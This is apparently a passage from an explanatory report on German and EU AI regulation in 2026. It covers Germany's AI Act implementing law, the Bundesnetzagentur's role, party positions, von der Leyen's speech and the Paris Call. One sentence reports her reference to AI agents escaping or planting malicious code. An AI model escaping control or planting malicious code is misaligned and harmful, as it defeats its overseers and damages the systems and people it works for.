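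He had in mind the kind of products exhibited at the fair, which according to Edinger included software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance, AI agents that organise production, and robots for assembly lines. Klingbeil was worried about men who own social networks and pay for election campaigns. A government can loosen rules for machine builders and tighten them for social networks such as X without contradicting itself.

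The AI Act makes this easier because it has separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models. If a German company puts an American model into a factory robot, exempting the robot does not exempt the model's developer. In March, Klingbeil had called for fewer reporting duties, so he may well have agreed with Merz about factories.

But Merz also promised to reduce the burden on AI in general, and an exemption for industry would help American suppliers of factory software as well as Siemens. He and Klingbeil clearly had different priorities, though their positions didn't contradict each other. Merz got part of what he wanted when the Digital Omnibus took machinery out of most of the AI Act.

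### Germany's implementing law

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each country has to appoint authorities to enforce it. Germany should have done so by August 2025. The collapse of the previous coalition and the early election delayed the law appointing them, according to heise online's *AI Act*, and the cabinet adopted a draft only in February 2026. The Bundestag passed it on 11 June, 16 days after Klingbeil's press conference.

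The law then went to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, which put it on the agenda for 10 July, according to the Hamburger Senat (2026). An attempt to send it to the committee that mediates between the two chambers failed, as Pappelbaum reported in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026). At the end of July the new supervisor announced in *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026) that it was taking up its role immediately.

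#### Who supervises what?

The main supervisor is the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), which also regulates electricity, telecommunications, post and railways. The German authorities enforce the AI Act's bans, high-risk rules and transparency duties, according to the Bundestag digital affairs committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). They also enforce people's right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI.

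The AI Act generally bans companies from using AI to read job applicants' emotions. An applicant in Germany who suspects that a company did this during a video interview can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which can demand information from the company and fine it up to €50,000 if it refuses to cooperate. If the company broke the ban, the AI Act allows a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

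Her complaint would end up elsewhere if the facts were slightly different:

- **A bank assessed her loan application with AI.** The financial regulator BaFin would usually be responsible.
- **A state university marked her exam with AI.** An authority chosen by that state would be responsible.
- **The fault lay in the general-purpose model behind the software.** The AI Office in Brussels would have to deal with the model's developer.

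The law therefore does little about the companies Klingbeil had in mind. The Bundesnetzagentur can check an American company's hiring software, but it does not supervise the developers of frontier models. The agency also needs the agreement of Klingbeil's own finance ministry before it takes enforcement measures against federal financial authorities, such as customs.

The agency also has to advise companies and run at least one "real-world laboratory", where they can test products before launch. A new coordination centre will support the other authorities and offer them training.

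Running the system will cost the federal government €15.9 million a year and the states €33.1 million, according to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*. The states' share works out to about €2 million each. The AfD said in committee that the Bundesnetzagentur would get 43 new posts. This is a small staff for a country of more than 80 million people, but the agency has until December 2027 to prepare for the first high-risk rules.

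#### How the parties voted

The governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted for the law. The AfD, the Greens and the Left voted against it, heise online reported. The Left had abstained in committee the day before. The official minutes of the Bundestag (2026) record that the law passed, but not how each party voted.

The opposition parties had different reasons. The AfD complained about bureaucracy and about spreading responsibility across six federal and 16 state authorities. The Greens thought the supervisors would be too weak and have too few resources. The Left welcomed the new authorities in principle but doubted that they would be independent enough.

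The Left objected that the Bundesnetzagentur's leaders would also run the agency's special chamber for supervising AI in sensitive areas such as policing, although the AI Act requires independent supervision. Without that independence, the government would have influence over the body that checks its own police. Data protection authorities, which are more independent of the government, had asked to supervise especially sensitive systems themselves.

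The SPD did get some changes. The digital committee will consult researchers, companies and civil society twice a year, and the government must review the new structure within 18 months. That review is due by about January 2028, less than two months after the first high-risk rules start, so the authorities will have had hardly any experience with the most important part of their job. A second review, due in 2029, should be more useful.

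The SPD voted with its coalition partner on stricter AI rules. In committee, it helped reject a Green resolution with 21 demands, including more staff for the agency, a public register of AI used by federal authorities, and a ban on AI-based biometric identification in public spaces. The Left had asked the government to resist any delay or weakening of AI rules at EU level. German coalition parties nearly always vote together, so the vote is weak evidence of what individual Social Democrats wanted. Still, the SPD as a party did not follow Klingbeil's call for an "offensive" in the first big AI vote after he made it.

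#### Too weak or too complicated?

AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, objected that authorities still don't have to tell the public where they use AI. It also criticized the lack of an independent advisory board. The law creates a register for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, but the public cannot see it. Secrecy is reasonable there, since a list of systems that control the power grid would help attackers, but it is much harder to justify for software that helps decide on welfare benefits.

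Business groups were more positive. In its comment on the draft, *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German AI association KI Bundesverband welcomed a clear contact point for start-ups but asked for less bureaucracy. In Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management, called the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur pragmatic but warned that the 16 states could interpret the same rules in 16 different ways.

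If universities in Munich and Hamburg bought the same exam-marking software, for example, one state's authority might accept it while the other ordered changes. The Bundestag added a joint committee of federal and state authorities to prevent such conflicts. The coordination centre can also issue non-binding recommendations on how to check a system, though Bitkom had asked for binding mechanisms. Companies and campaigners disagree about how strict the rules should be, but both would benefit if the authorities applied them consistently.

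### Klingbeil's repetition in July

Klingbeil returned to the subject on 17 July at the Franco-German ministerial council, in the interview announced in *Müssen dem Denken der Tech Bros aus den USA etwas entgegensetzen*. France, with its digital tax and Mistral, was a natural ally against the "tech bros". But in calling for European unity, Klingbeil still did not specify which AI rules he wanted.

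In the autumn, Klingbeil and the SPD's parliamentary group turned to taxes and the funding of the welfare state. A tax would not require AI companies to test their models or report accidents.

### Should Europe slow AI down?

In September the heads of several leading American AI companies, men whose power Klingbeil feared, called, at least in public, for slower development of the most advanced models. One of them, Musk, suggested that companies check each other's systems, according to Rudl (2026) in *„Wir wollen Künstliche Intelligenz“*.

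*Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* (2026) reported on 14 September that the German government was sceptical about slowing AI development in Europe. A day later, Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary in Wildberger's ministry, warned that Europe could become a spectator in AI. He said Europe focused too much on regulation and was falling behind the United States and China, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026). He also wanted companies to invest more in AI data centres.

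The government had a good argument against slowing down *European* developers. They have a small share of the world's computing power and are behind the frontier, so slowing them down would do little to make the most dangerous models safer. It would also make Europe more dependent on those models.

But Germany could have rejected a slowdown at home and still supported limits on frontier models from abroad, which would have been closer to Klingbeil's call. Jarzombek's warning was at odds with it and probably overstated the role of regulation, since scarce capital and fragmented markets seem to explain much more of Europe's gap.

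#### Von der Leyen's answer

Commission President von der Leyen took a different approach in her State of the Union speech on 16 September. "We want AI," she said, adding that humans had to keep control of it. Rudl reported that she wanted Europe to concentrate on using AI in five sectors where it has valuable data: health, transport, farming and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space.

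She also warned that advanced models could be dangerous, and said recent cases of AI agents escaping or planting malicious code were only a foretaste. She called the AI Act a decisive part of the "guardrails" and said Europe would work with Canada, Britain and other partners on model testing, verification and early warnings. This approach was more realistic than Klingbeil's picture of Europe regulating almost alone.

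Most surprisingly, she offered to invite the leading frontier developers to talks about how the Commission could support their efforts to control the pace of development. She was therefore more open to a slowdown than Berlin had been two days earlier. The two positions are compatible if only frontier developers slow down, because few of them are European.

Reactions in the European Parliament were mixed. Sceptics pointed out that most leading AI developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Kann die EU KI wirklich bremsen, trotz von der Leyens Versprechen?* (2026). Their objection is stronger against regulating development than against regulating products, because the EU has little power over a model that an American company uses only in the United States.

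Rudl wrote that AI companies resist regulation and prefer to police themselves, and that democracies have to restrain the companies as well as the technology. Talks with the companies are still useful because the Commission needs to know what they are planning, but if the talks replace enforcement, the companies will have a large say in their own limits.

### Merz at the Digital Summit

At the government's Digital Summit on 2 November, Merz sounded more like Klingbeil than he had in Hannover. He said an "epochal change" would shift power and resources on a huge scale, and that AI policy was social policy. He also asked who would be able to shape the technological foundations of their own freedom.

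In *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026), the digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie suspects that Klingbeil's speechwriter had read *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical that prompted his remarks in May. The group recommends that politicians take more seriously a passage in which the Pope warns that small, influential groups can steer information and influence democracy. Klingbeil had said something similar about Musk and Thiel.

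The group sees a large gap between the speech and the government's actions. It describes German digital policy as mainly industrial policy and says Berlin tends to push for deregulation in Brussels. Leisegang (2026), in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, similarly complains that most of the speech was about AI as a solution to economic and social problems. Both criticise the government for hardly involving civil society in the summit.

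The government's AI task force published a report at the summit that supports their reading. The task force wants AI to revive growth and make up for a shortage of skilled workers, and says Germany has at most 18 months to set the right course. Wildberger said the country's "comeback" would succeed only if it embraced AI.

The German government now wants German companies to use American frontier models for the time being, while Europe develops its own. The Zentrum argues that governments have done much the same for decades and that dependence on American companies kept growing. This is a fair warning, but companies that gave up the best models today would become less competitive long before a European alternative was ready. The strategy's success depends on whether the government puts enough money and effort into developing European models.

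#### The conflict over data protection

In Brussels, the government also wants to weaken the GDPR so that developers can train AI models on personal data, according to Leisegang. He objects that this would harm people and help companies, most of all the dominant American and Chinese ones.

He is probably right about who would gain most. Google and Meta hold far more data about Europeans than Mistral does, so permission to train on such data is worth more to them. European start-ups would benefit too, but a general exemption would give the biggest advantage to the companies Klingbeil wanted Europe to compete with. An exemption only for small developers would avoid this, although people would then have weaker protection against small companies than against large ones.

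Whether the EU loosens the GDPR is a better test of Klingbeil's call than Merz's speech in Hannover, because loosening it would remove a limit on the American platforms themselves, whereas exempting machinery mostly concerns European manufacturers.

### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, a week after the summit. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web. It is unconfirmed whether Germany signed.

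A German signature on the Paris Call would have little legal effect. The signatories promised outside tests "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The AI Act's duties for the most advanced models already go further. The Paris Call could still be useful for sharing warnings with countries outside the EU. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

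### AI rules in December 2026

| What was called for | What was done | By whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "offensive" on regulation (Klingbeil, May) | Formal questions to AI developers, using powers from the 2024 AI Act | European Commission | Commission assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic; no fines under the AI Act |
| Less regulation of industrial AI (Merz, April) | Machinery taken out of most of the AI Act | European Parliament and Council | In force; replacement requirements due by August 2028 |
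| A German AI supervisor (required by the AI Act) | Implementing law | Bundestag and Bundesrat | Bundesnetzagentur at work since July; first high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| Slower frontier development (American company leaders, September) | Rejected for Europe in Berlin; talks with developers announced in Brussels | German government; von der Leyen | No binding EU limit on the pace of development |
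| Looser data protection for AI training (German government) | Push to change the GDPR | German government | Not yet law as of early November |
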